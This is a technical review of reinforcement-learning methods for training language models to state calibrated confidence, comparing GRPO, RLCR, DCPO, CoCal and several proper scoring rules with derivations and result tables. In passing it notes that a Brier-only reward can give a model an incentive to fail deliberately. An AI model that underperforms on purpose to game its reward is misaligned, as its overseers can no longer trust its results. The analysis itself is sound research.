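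The first experiment used a synthetic task with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was a table that held, for each category, an adjustable probability of writing each value from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down one gene in a real laboratory experiment would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. It wrote responses in groups of four, each giving a percentage from 1 to 99.

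| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up stating 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below 0.5, as the approximation predicts. True probabilities above 0.5 average about 0.75, so stating 0.99 for all of them produces a gap of about 0.24, which matches the measured ECE. AUROC also fell, because two values cannot rank 20 categories. Accuracy was the same for all four algorithms, since it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. GRPO's clipping rule made no difference, even at a very strict setting.

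The gene result is less reliable as a comparison of finished models. Standard GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the model at the same late step as the others to see where its training was heading. Stopping earlier would presumably have given a lower ECE.

All these models were trained with the logarithmic reward. The Brier reward appears only in the calculation of advantages, and Bereket and Leskovec hypothesize that the finding extends to other strictly proper scoring rules.

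*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme. These shares don't measure calibration directly, since some events are almost certain, but the model also stated a probability of 1 in cases where its reasoning expressed doubt. Removing the division also caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish.

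*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, in which paired runs differed only in whether they used the division. The division made both the Brier and the logarithmic scores progressively worse, whichever one the model was trained on, and did not significantly affect accuracy. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the damage was calibration error, with the forecasts becoming too extreme.

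### When each response has its own answer

In RLCR, each response has its own answer, so one group can contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO divides all the rewards in that group by the same number, so the penalty for a confident mistake keeps its size relative to the group's other rewards. The shared-event result therefore doesn't directly apply to RLCR.

With a plain right-or-wrong reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation mainly changes how much each question counts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives a weighting factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the question. The factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.9, so very easy and very hard questions count more than those of medium difficulty.

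Under RLCR, some groups contain only right or only wrong answers, which causes a further distortion. As in a group that forecasts a shared event, the outcome is the same for every answer and only the confidence differs. In an all-right group, the answer with the highest confidence gets the highest reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnifies its tiny lead.

Suppose each response has probability p = 0.9 of being right, and in each group of eight, four responses state 0.90 and four state 0.99, regardless of whether they are right. Stating 0.90 receives 0.0081 more reward on average. But in 43% of groups all eight responses are right (0.9⁸ = 0.43), and dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives 0.99 an advantage of +1 and 0.90 an advantage of −1. Over all groups, the expected advantage of 0.99 is about 0.86 higher than that of 0.90, with almost none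 of the difference coming from groups that mix right and wrong responses.

On a question with p = 0.1, all-wrong groups are just as common, and in those groups the lowest stated confidence gets the highest advantage. The division therefore pushes confidence up on easy questions and down on hard ones. It matters less when p is in the middle of the range. At p = 0.6, fewer than 2% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong, and a stated confidence of 0.6 still has a higher expected advantage than 0.95.

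Larger groups are less often uniform. With 32 responses and p = 0.9, 3.4% of groups are all correct, which is still enough to favor a stated confidence of 0.99 over 0.90. Discarding uniform groups, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the main source of the distortion but also the useful signal in those groups.

Damani and colleagues avoided the problem in their RLCR runs by leaving out the division, following Turtel and colleagues. A later comparison, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR in groups of eight and kept the division. On problems from the 2024 AMC, an American school mathematics competition, over 99% of the trained model's stated confidences were in the lowest or the highest of ten bins. The division should produce this pattern, but a single run cannot show that it was the cause.

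### One advantage for the whole response

Even without the division, the confidence tokens receive a noisy signal. Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one with the same confidence c by 1 − (1 − c)² + c² = 2c.

At c = 0.95, a correct answer earns 1.9 points more than a wrong one. With p = 0.6, this gap produces the standard deviation of 0.93 mentioned earlier, while lowering the confidence to 0.6 raises the average reward by only 0.1225. The reward therefore depends much more on whether the answer happens to be right than on whether the stated confidence is calibrated.

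The table shows the advantages for a model that almost always states 0.95, so that the average reward is about 0.24.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, states 0.95 | 0.9975 | +0.76 |
| Wrong, states 0.95 | −0.9025 | −1.14 |
| Right, states 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.60 |
| Wrong, states 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.60 |

A right answer with too much confidence therefore makes "0.95" more likely, and a wrong answer with calibrated confidence makes "0.6" less likely. Over many responses, the advantage averages zero for 0.95 and +0.1225 for 0.6. This difference is exactly the gain in the Brier reward, so sharing one advantage adds noise but no bias.

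The noise determines how many responses it takes to detect this gain. The earlier figure of about 30 answers applies only when the same answers are scored under both confidence values. In training, each response states only one value, so the comparison is between separate responses and takes about 320 for each value. That number would fall to about 55 if the confidence tokens received only the Brier reward, without the extra point for a right answer.

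The shared advantage also affects the reasoning tokens. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer earns 1.9 points more than a wrong one, almost twice the difference under RLVR. The difference falls to 0.2 points at a confidence of 0.1, and to zero at a confidence of 0. A model that has learned to state very low confidence on hard questions therefore has little incentive to get better at them. Dividing by the standard deviation can restore the incentive when all the responses state the same low confidence, but not when they all state exactly 0.

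### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that noise is only part of the problem, and that for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy opposes the one that improves calibration.

Their argument concerns one question. Let q be the model's success rate on it and m its mean confidence over all the responses it might give. They assume that m is above q and that right responses tend to be more confident than wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then also raises the mean confidence, which is already too high. Conversely, shifting probability away from confident responses lowers the mean but removes more right responses than wrong ones. Formally, the inner product of the two gradients equals the covariance between correctness and confidence, multiplied by a negative number. (They use an inner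 product that measures changes in the model's output probabilities, not in its weights.)

The proof treats q as a fixed target when it computes the calibration gradient. But q is the model's own accuracy, and training changes it. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between m and q from below. With a squared calibration error, (m − q)², the inner product including this effect is

2(m − q) × [q(1 − q) − covariance of correctness and confidence]

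The covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference is at most 1, so the bracket is never negative and the two gradients do not conflict for an overconfident model.

RLCR's reward also differs from the objective in the proof because it scores each response separately. At a given confidence c, the Brier term gives a right answer 2c − 1 more than a wrong one. This difference adds to the correctness reward when c is above 0.5 and works against it when c is below 0.5, but never outweighs it. If RLCR reduces accuracy, it is therefore more likely to do so on hard questions where the model states low confidence than on the overconfident answers that Ma and colleagues' argument concerns.

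### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), doesn't depend on that proof, because separating the two signals also removes noise.

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, followed by a marker and its confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on z.
3. The confidence tokens receive an advantage based on −|c − t|. The target t is 0.5q̂ + 0.5z, where q̂ is the fraction of the group's answers that are right.
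4. GRPO computes each advantage separately, with its own mean and standard deviation, and applies it only to its own tokens.

The target is the same mixture that CalibSFT uses, but the reward is based on the absolute difference from that target instead of a Brier score, and it is not proper. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question are right and the model cannot tell which. The target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Stating 0.8 gives an average error of 0.20, while stating the true accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.24, so the reward favors overconfidence. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to the right average confidence, but their proof holds only for strictly proper rules and so does not cover the reward they use.

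In practice, this flaw does not seem to have been the main limit on calibration. Using only the group's accuracy as the target almost eliminates the flaw, yet this version had the highest ECE in the tests, 0.209. Using only the response's own correctness gave 0.138, and an equal mixture of the two gave 0.128.

The closest test of shared credit is a version of DCPO without the separation. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, this version had an ECE of 0.258, twice that of full DCPO, and an accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 60.8% for full DCPO.

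### A separate network for confidence

Ni and colleagues remove confidence from reinforcement learning entirely. Their method, CoCal, trains the language model with GRPO on correctness alone. A small second network, the companion, reads the language model's internal activations for each response and learns to predict whether the answer is right. In one version, it minimises the Brier score of its predictions. Because the companion outputs a number directly, rarely stated values and shared advantages no longer affect how confidence is learned.

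Both papers trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps and tested it on the same five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives averages, with accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Ni and colleagues | ECE, Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no confidence requested | 60.4 | – | 63.8 | – |
| GRPO, confidence requested | 57.4 | 0.372 | 60.2 | 0.339 |
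| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 | 53.9 | 0.105 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 | 58.8 | 0.139 |
| CoCal (trained on z) | – | – | 63.8 | 0.096 |

CoCal has the best results, and its accuracy equals that of ordinary GRPO because the companion never changes the language model. Its calibration advantage over RLCR is small on mathematics but larger on factual questions, which none of the methods had trained on. On those questions, a version of CoCal whose targets also reflect the group's accuracy had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. The companion adds only about 0.2 milliseconds per response.

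However, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that CoCal does not improve the language model's own stated confidence, and that the companion needs access to the model's internal activations. A user who sees only the text gets no benefit. The result does suggest that the activations contain more information about the model's errors than its stated confidence does.

DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR in Ma and colleagues' runs but a higher one in Ni and colleagues'. The discrimination results also differ. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for DCPO and 0.62 for RLCR, while Ni and colleagues report 0.96 and 0.97. Accuracy is therefore the stronger evidence for separating the rewards, because DCPO did better on it in both papers.

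### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Part of RLCR's apparent accuracy loss comes from the prompt. In both papers, just asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by three to four points. RLCR was less accurate than GRPO under that prompt by 0.9 points in Ma and colleagues' runs and by 6.3 points in Ni and colleagues'.

In Ma and colleagues' runs, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO only on the two hardest benchmarks, as expected from the weak incentive at low confidence. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 32.8% for RLCR and 40.0% for GRPO with confidence requested, while RLCR was slightly ahead on MATH-500 and both sets of AMC problems. The AIME has only 30 questions, each attempted four times, so the gap is about nine answers out of 120 and could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for their results on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, where RLCR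 was less accurate than GRPO on all five benchmarks, although the prompt may again account for some of the difference.

In Damani and colleagues' runs, RLCR's accuracy stayed within about one point of RLVR's on both training tasks. These runs also gave every token the same advantage, so shared credit does not always reduce accuracy. They left out the division, and they used groups of 32 instead of eight, which makes uniform groups rarer and the baseline less noisy. They also used a different starting model and different training questions, so we cannot tell from these results which of the differences preserved accuracy. Running RLCR with and without the division on the same model and questions would test the effect of the division directly.

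## Scoring rules that penalise overconfidence more

The Brier reward penalises overstating and understating confidence equally. If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct, stating 0.8 and stating 0.4 both lower the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.6. Since language models mostly overstate their confidence, an obvious remedy is a rule that penalises overstatement more than understatement. Several groups have trained models with such rules. Penalising overstatement more heavily tends to lower a model's average confidence, but it doesn't give the model new confidence values to choose from.

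### How a proper rule can be asymmetric

A strictly proper rule must have its highest expected reward at c = p, but the reward can fall faster on one side of the peak than on the other. The threshold weights w(t) from the earlier table of scoring rules show how. Stating c instead of p lowers the expected reward by

∫ w(t) |t − p| dt, taken between p and c

The Brier score gives every threshold t a weight of 2, so the extra expected penalty for stating c when the true probability is p is (c − p)². If the weight instead rises with t, thresholds above p count for more than those equally far below it, so overstating confidence is penalised more than understating it by the same amount.

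*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* states a similar condition in terms of the second derivative of the expected reward with respect to c, which measures how sharply the reward curve bends. If this derivative strictly decreases as c rises, for every p, then overstating confidence reduces the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount. The slope is zero at c = p, and the curve bends more sharply above p than below it, so the slope is steeper at p + δ than at p − δ. Adding up the slopes from p outward therefore gives a larger loss on the upper side. For the Brier reward, the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the losses on the two sides are equal.

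The paper builds a range of rewards on this principle. All of them include a reward for correctness, and all run from 0 for a wrong answer with c = 0 to 1 for a right answer with c = 1. One family, called Underconfidence-k, has a parameter k > 0:

- right answer: [kc + ln(1 − kc/(1 + k))] / (k − ln(1 + k))
- wrong answer: [kc + (k + 1) ln(1 − kc/(1 + k))] / (k − ln(1 + k))

As k approaches 0, these formulas approach the RLCR reward. As k grows, they approach a much simpler rule, the Brier-log hybrid:

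- right answer: c
- wrong answer: c + ln(1 − c)

The hybrid's expected reward is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Its second derivative, −(1 − p)/(1 − c)², becomes more negative as c rises, so the rule meets the condition. A second family, Overconfidence-k, has the opposite asymmetry and approaches the plain right-or-wrong reward as k grows.

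The table gives the loss in expected reward from three wrong statements when p = 0.6.

| Rule | Weight w(t) | Stating 0.4 | Stating 0.8 | Stating 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 169 / (1 + 1000t) | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 3.95 / (1 + 4t) | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| RLCR (Brier) | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 6.69 / (5 − 4t) | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.255 |
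| Brier-log hybrid | 1 / (1 − t) | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.482 |
| Logarithmic score | 1 / (t(1 − t)) | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.556 |

The logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence only when the answer is more likely right than wrong (p > 0.5), so it does not belong to this range. It heavily penalises confidence values near either end of the scale, including low ones. When p = 0.3, stating 0.1 instead of 0.3 raises the expected penalty by 0.154, while stating 0.5 raises it by only 0.082.

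### The bias of trained models

*On the effectiveness of reward functions* covers seven model-dataset combinations, drawn from three small models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B) and four datasets. None of the runs divides by the group's standard deviation. The main measure is accuracy minus mean stated confidence, which is negative when a model is overconfident on average.

In six of the seven combinations, this bias broadly followed the predicted order, from most overconfident under the plain correctness reward to least overconfident under the hybrid. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. According to the paper, this was because many responses were badly formatted, which lowered accuracy and so distorted the measure.

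On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B remained clearly overconfident under the correctness reward and slightly less so under Overconfidence-1000. The RLCR reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. The Brier reward therefore left little miscalibration for a steeper rule to correct on this dataset.

Every strictly proper rule has its optimum at c = p, so it isn't obvious why the choice of rule should affect the bias. The paper suggests that a model unsure of its own success probability gains by erring on the side that is penalised less, but uncertainty about p cannot have this effect, because the expected reward is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, every stated confidence has the same expected reward as if p were known to be 0.6, so the best stated confidence is still 0.6.

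A rule that penalises overconfidence more can make a model underconfident on average if its stated confidence varies randomly. Suppose half of the model's statements are 0.2 above some centre and half are 0.2 below it. With p = 0.6, the best centre is 0.6 under the Brier reward but about 0.52 under the hybrid, because lowering all the statements avoids the more heavily penalised errors at the top. A model that writes its confidence by sampling does vary in this way, so the underconfidence can last until training removes the variation.

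Unfinished training is another possible cause. If a model starts out overconfident, a rule with larger losses at high confidence may lower its confidence further in the same number of steps. The rules in the table differ in strength as well as in shape. The penalty for stating 0.95 is about a tenth as large under Overconfidence-1000 as under RLCR, so a model trained with Overconfidence-1000 might stay overconfident even if the rule were symmetric. A run with a weak but symmetric reward, such as z − 0.1(c − z)², would help separate the two explanations.

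Zero average bias is also a weaker result than calibration. A model that is 0.2 too confident on hard questions and 0.2 too cautious on equally many easy ones has no average bias. A rule that lowers its confidence everywhere would reduce its overconfidence on the hard questions but make it even more overcautious on the easy ones.

### What the hybrid cost in accuracy

The hybrid did much worse than the other rules on one dataset, DeepMath. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training, in per cent, at three levels of difficulty.

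| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 53.2 | 40.5 | 41.7 |
| RLCR (Brier) | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 39.1 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 33.1 | 22.6 | 29.2 |

The hybrid's accuracy was 18 points below RLCR's on the easy questions. On BigMath, the two were within about half a point of each other at every level. On the two datasets of multi-step factual questions, the hybrid's accuracy was between half a point and two points lower.

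The hybrid's expected reward for an honest model always rises with p, so unlike the Brier reward alone, it gives the model no incentive to fail deliberately. The loss on DeepMath must therefore come from how training proceeds, and the formula suggests two possible reasons.

The first is the size of the penalty. The models stated whole numbers from 0 to 100, which the reward function converted to values between 0.005 and 0.995. A wrong answer with the highest confidence received −4.3 under the hybrid and −0.99 under RLCR, while a right answer received about 1 under both. If a model starts out overconfident and often wrong, these penalties dominate its early updates.

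The second is that the hybrid gives a weaker incentive to be right at low confidence. At a given c, a right answer earns −ln(1 − c) more than a wrong one under the hybrid and 2c more under RLCR. The hybrid's difference is smaller whenever c is below about 0.8. At c = 0.3 it is 0.36 instead of 0.6, and near zero it is about half of RLCR's. A model could therefore avoid the large penalties by lowering its confidence, and then have less incentive to improve its answers.

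Neither reason explains why accuracy held up on the hard BigMath questions, where the model answered only about 32% correctly. The hybrid might have made training unstable on one dataset by chance, and repeated runs would show whether the drop in accuracy is typical.

### Rules as averages over abstention thresholds

The choice between these rules can also start from the people who will use the stated confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the RLCR reward from a quiz in which the model may decline to answer:

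1. A user sets a threshold t. The system shows the answer if c is at least t and otherwise abstains.
2. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. Answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it beats abstaining exactly when p > t.
3. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reward for stating c is the average over all thresholds.
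4. A right answer earns 1 for every threshold up to c and 2t − 1 for every threshold above it, which averages to c + (c − c²) = 2c − c².
5. A wrong answer earns −1 up to c and 2t − 1 above it, which averages to −c + (c − c²) = −c².

Both results equal z − (c − z)², the RLCR reward. The derivation also fixes the balance between correctness and calibration, which would otherwise need tuning.

Other distributions of thresholds give other rules. Wu and colleagues also use a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off at a small distance ε from 0 and 1, which emphasises very lenient and very strict users. With L = ln((1 − ε)/ε), and with c restricted to the same range, the average reward is

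- ln(c/ε) / L for a right answer
- ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) / L for a wrong answer

This is the logarithmic score with an added reward for correctness, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The scaling shrinks its penalties. If ε = 0.001, for example, stating 0.95 when p = 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.081, compared with 0.123 under RLCR. Stating 0.99 lowers it by 0.170, compared with 0.152 under RLCR. So when the two rewards cover the same range, the logarithmic one penalises overconfidence more only very close to certainty.

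The hybrid is the average score, over equally likely thresholds, in the quiz described earlier, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A right answer averages c and a wrong one averages c + ln(1 − c). The best decision at each threshold is the same in both quizzes, but the points differ. A wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses 9 points in this quiz, so strict thresholds dominate the average. Making all thresholds equally likely is therefore not neutral by itself, because the result also depends on how the quiz is scaled.

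If most users accept only answers given with very high confidence, errors near the top of the confidence scale do the most harm. An asymmetric rule that weights these errors heavily measures that harm more accurately, which is a better reason to use one than the hope of fixing training.

### Training with threshold-based rewards

Wu and colleagues first tried the quiz directly. They drew a random t for each training question, put it in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. The model's refusals hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers attribute this to noise from sampling thresholds, since the penalty t/(1 − t) reaches 99 points at t = 0.99. This noise goes away if the model states its confidence and the formula averages over thresholds.

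They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the averaged rewards and compared four models. Three state their confidence, and each was trained with a different reward: correctness alone, the RLCR reward or the logarithmic reward. The fourth takes its confidence from PPO's second network, which learns to predict the reward by minimising squared error. Each cell gives a smoothed ECE, which avoids fixed bins, followed by AUROC. BeyondAIME contains 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest AIME questions.

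| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.223 / 0.877 | 0.301 / 0.886 | 0.560 / 0.786 |
| RLCR (Brier) | 0.032 / 0.955 | 0.077 / 0.951 | 0.177 / 0.902 |
| Logarithmic | 0.075 / 0.894 | 0.084 / 0.900 | 0.174 / 0.854 |
| PPO's second network | 0.070 / 0.909 | 0.042 / 0.938 | 0.061 / 0.881 |

The model trained with the logarithmic reward was not clearly better calibrated than the one trained with the Brier reward, and its discrimination was worse on all three tests. On BeyondAIME, it did worse even on logarithmic loss, the measure it was trained to reduce, averaging 0.722 compared with 0.527 for the Brier-trained model.

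Wu and colleagues trained the model with the logarithmic reward using GRPO and the others using PPO, because they found GRPO more stable for that reward. The difference in results could therefore come from the algorithm rather than the scoring rule. Their need for a different algorithm is at least a hint that the logarithmic reward is harder to train with.

The logarithmic model did score higher than the Brier model on what Wu and colleagues call the gain in signal-to-noise ratio, at 1.10 compared with 0.80 on BeyondAIME. This measure equals the logarithm of the ratio of mean confidence in right answers to mean confidence in wrong ones, so the logarithmic model was about 3.0 times as confident when right as when wrong, and the Brier model about 2.2 times. A higher ratio is useful for filtering out errors, but it is not evidence of better calibration, because a model can also raise it by stating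 values near zero too often.

The second network uses the same squared error as the Brier reward, but on BeyondAIME its calibration error was about a third that of the model's stated confidence. The network outputs a number directly and learns from the exact gradient, so the difference there comes from how the confidence is learned, not from the scoring rule. However, the stated confidence was better calibrated on AIME 2024 and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

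No model did well on SimpleQA. The Brier-trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.459, down from 0.821 before training, and the remaining error must be almost entirely overconfidence. Wu and colleagues give no SimpleQA result for the logarithmic reward, so we cannot tell whether it would have reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar questions further.

### A logarithmic reward with the answers held fixed

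Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the strongest results for a logarithmic reward. Their model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They clip the confidence c to between 0.001 and 0.999 to limit the effect of extreme values, and they rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1.

On this coarse scale, the rule's harsher penalty near certainty raises the threshold for stating 10 instead of 9. Moving from 9 to 10 lowers the reward for a wrong answer by about 44 times as much as it raises the reward for a right one, so stating 10 gives a higher expected reward only if p is above 0.978. Under the Brier reward, the ratio is 19 and the break-even point is 0.95.

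The training also differs from RLCR in that the algorithm (PPO) treats the answer the model has already written as fixed and updates only the confidence that follows. The model therefore cannot increase its reward by giving a worse answer. There is also no reward for correctness, so the updates to the confidence tokens avoid the noise it would add.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained five models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested each on held-out questions from the same set. They also tested the trained Llama 3 8B on two multiple-choice sets it had not trained on.

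| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B on MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

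Llama 3 8B's stated confidence was mostly 8 or more before training. Afterwards it covered a much wider range, including low values, while the model's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes overcome a concentrated starting distribution.

The results do not show that the logarithmic rule was responsible for the success, because Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not train a model with a Brier reward for comparison. Any of three other features of the experiment could account for it. The model had only 11 confidence values to choose from, so each one probably had a higher starting probability than it would on a scale of 101. The fixed answers removed most of the noise. Training ran for seven days on one graphics card.

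In the closest comparison, by Wang and colleagues, training with a version of this reward produced a higher ECE than RLCR on mathematics and a lower one elsewhere. That version followed a separate stage of training for correctness, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

The starting model seems to matter more than the scoring rule. Qwen 2.5 7B ended with five times the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B under the logarithmic reward. Qwen was also the less calibrated of the two when Li and colleagues trained both with a Brier score, using different questions and a different training method.

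### What a steeper rule leaves unchanged

The table compares the RLCR reward with the hybrid, the steepest of the asymmetric rules above. It uses the earlier example of a model that states 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.6 in the other 2%, when p = 0.6.

| | RLCR (Brier) | Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in expected reward from stating 0.6 instead of 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.482 |
| Slope for the logit of 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.0094 |
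| Time until the model states 0.6 in half its attempts | 232 | 59 |
| Responses of each kind needed to detect the gain | 320 | 40 |
| Groups of eight with no 0.6 | 85% | 85% |

The hybrid makes the slope about four times as large, which for a choice between only two values has the same average effect as a larger step size. Unlike a larger step size, the hybrid also makes the gain easier to detect, because the gain grows fourfold while the noise from right and wrong answers grows much less.

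But the last row is the same for both rules, because a rule only scores responses the model has already written and cannot add 0.6 to a group in which no response states it. The slope is also still proportional to πᵢ, the probability that the model writes the value. If the model initially stated 0.6 in only 0.1% of attempts, the hybrid would need a time of about 1,050, more than four times what RLCR needs when starting from 2%.

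When a model has more values to choose from, a steeper rule can even make it move less directly towards the right one. In the earlier example, a model states 0.95 in 60% of attempts, 0.85 in 38% and 0.6 in 2%. The logit of 0.85 rises almost seven times as fast as that of 0.6 under the Brier reward, and 11 times as fast under the hybrid. Both logits rise faster under the hybrid, but the model moves even more strongly towards 0.85, the nearest common value, because most of the hybrid's penalty is near the top of the scale and a small step down avoids much of it.

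ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, has the same limit. It computes the expected score exactly, which removes the sampling noise but not the factor πᵢ. In the example with two values, replacing its Brier score with the hybrid would raise the slope for 0.6 from 0.0024 to 0.0094, but the slope would still depend on the starting probability in the same way.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also weakens the effect of a steeper rule. Multiplying every reward by four has no effect, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Even without this division, an optimiser such as Adam cancels most of the change. The hybrid does more than rescale the reward, so it keeps some of its advantage. In the two-value example, its gain from stating 0.6 is about four times RLCR's, or about 2.5 times when each gain is divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards.

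If a group's answers are all right or all wrong and state only two different confidence values, a harsher penalty for overconfidence makes no difference. Every strictly proper rule ranks the two values in the same order, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards then gives the same pair of advantages as under the Brier reward.

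## What training runs show about calibration

The strongest published result for RLCR comes from the open model Qwen2.5-7B, whose calibration error on one set of factual questions fell to about the lowest value the test could measure. RLCR improved calibration much less on some other models and on questions unlike those in training.

Training can improve calibration, discrimination or both. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures calibration by ECE and discrimination by AUROC. Either improvement may fail to carry over to new kinds of questions.

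### The original RLCR runs

Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it normally requires facts from two of them. They removed one of these two from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The main test used 1,000 new questions with both paragraphs in place. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems.

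| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

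RLCR's accuracy was within a point of RLVR's on both tasks, and its calibration was far better. An ECE of 0.03 is hard to improve on, because even a perfectly calibrated model would by chance score about 0.02 to 0.04 on 1,000 questions.

The RLVR model is a weak baseline, though. It wasn't trained to state a confidence, so the researchers added a sentence to its finished answer and had the model fill in the number. On HotpotQA, its ECE equals one minus its accuracy, which means it stated almost exactly 100% every time. The same is true on the six other datasets they tested it on.

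The comparison with the untrained model has a different problem, because accuracy also rose. If the untrained model was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence on HotpotQA was about 0.93. With confidence unchanged, the rise in accuracy to 62.1% alone would have cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.31. So a little under half of the fall in ECE to 0.03 came from better answers, and the rest from lower stated confidence.

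### How much came from lowering confidence everywhere

A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 0.62 confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21 and RLVR 0.37, so stating the same confidence for every answer would have achieved about five sixths of RLCR's improvement over RLVR.

The model trained with RLCR learned to do more than state the same confidence every time. Its stated confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and accuracy rose with confidence roughly as calibration requires. Its AUROC of 0.69 was also well above chance.

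Some of this skill may be noticing missing evidence. On 500 questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, AUROC was 0.80. A missing paragraph is a visible sign that an answer is likely to be wrong, which made it easy for the model to learn from. ECE on these questions was 0.08, while the figure of 0.03 comes from questions slightly different from those in training.

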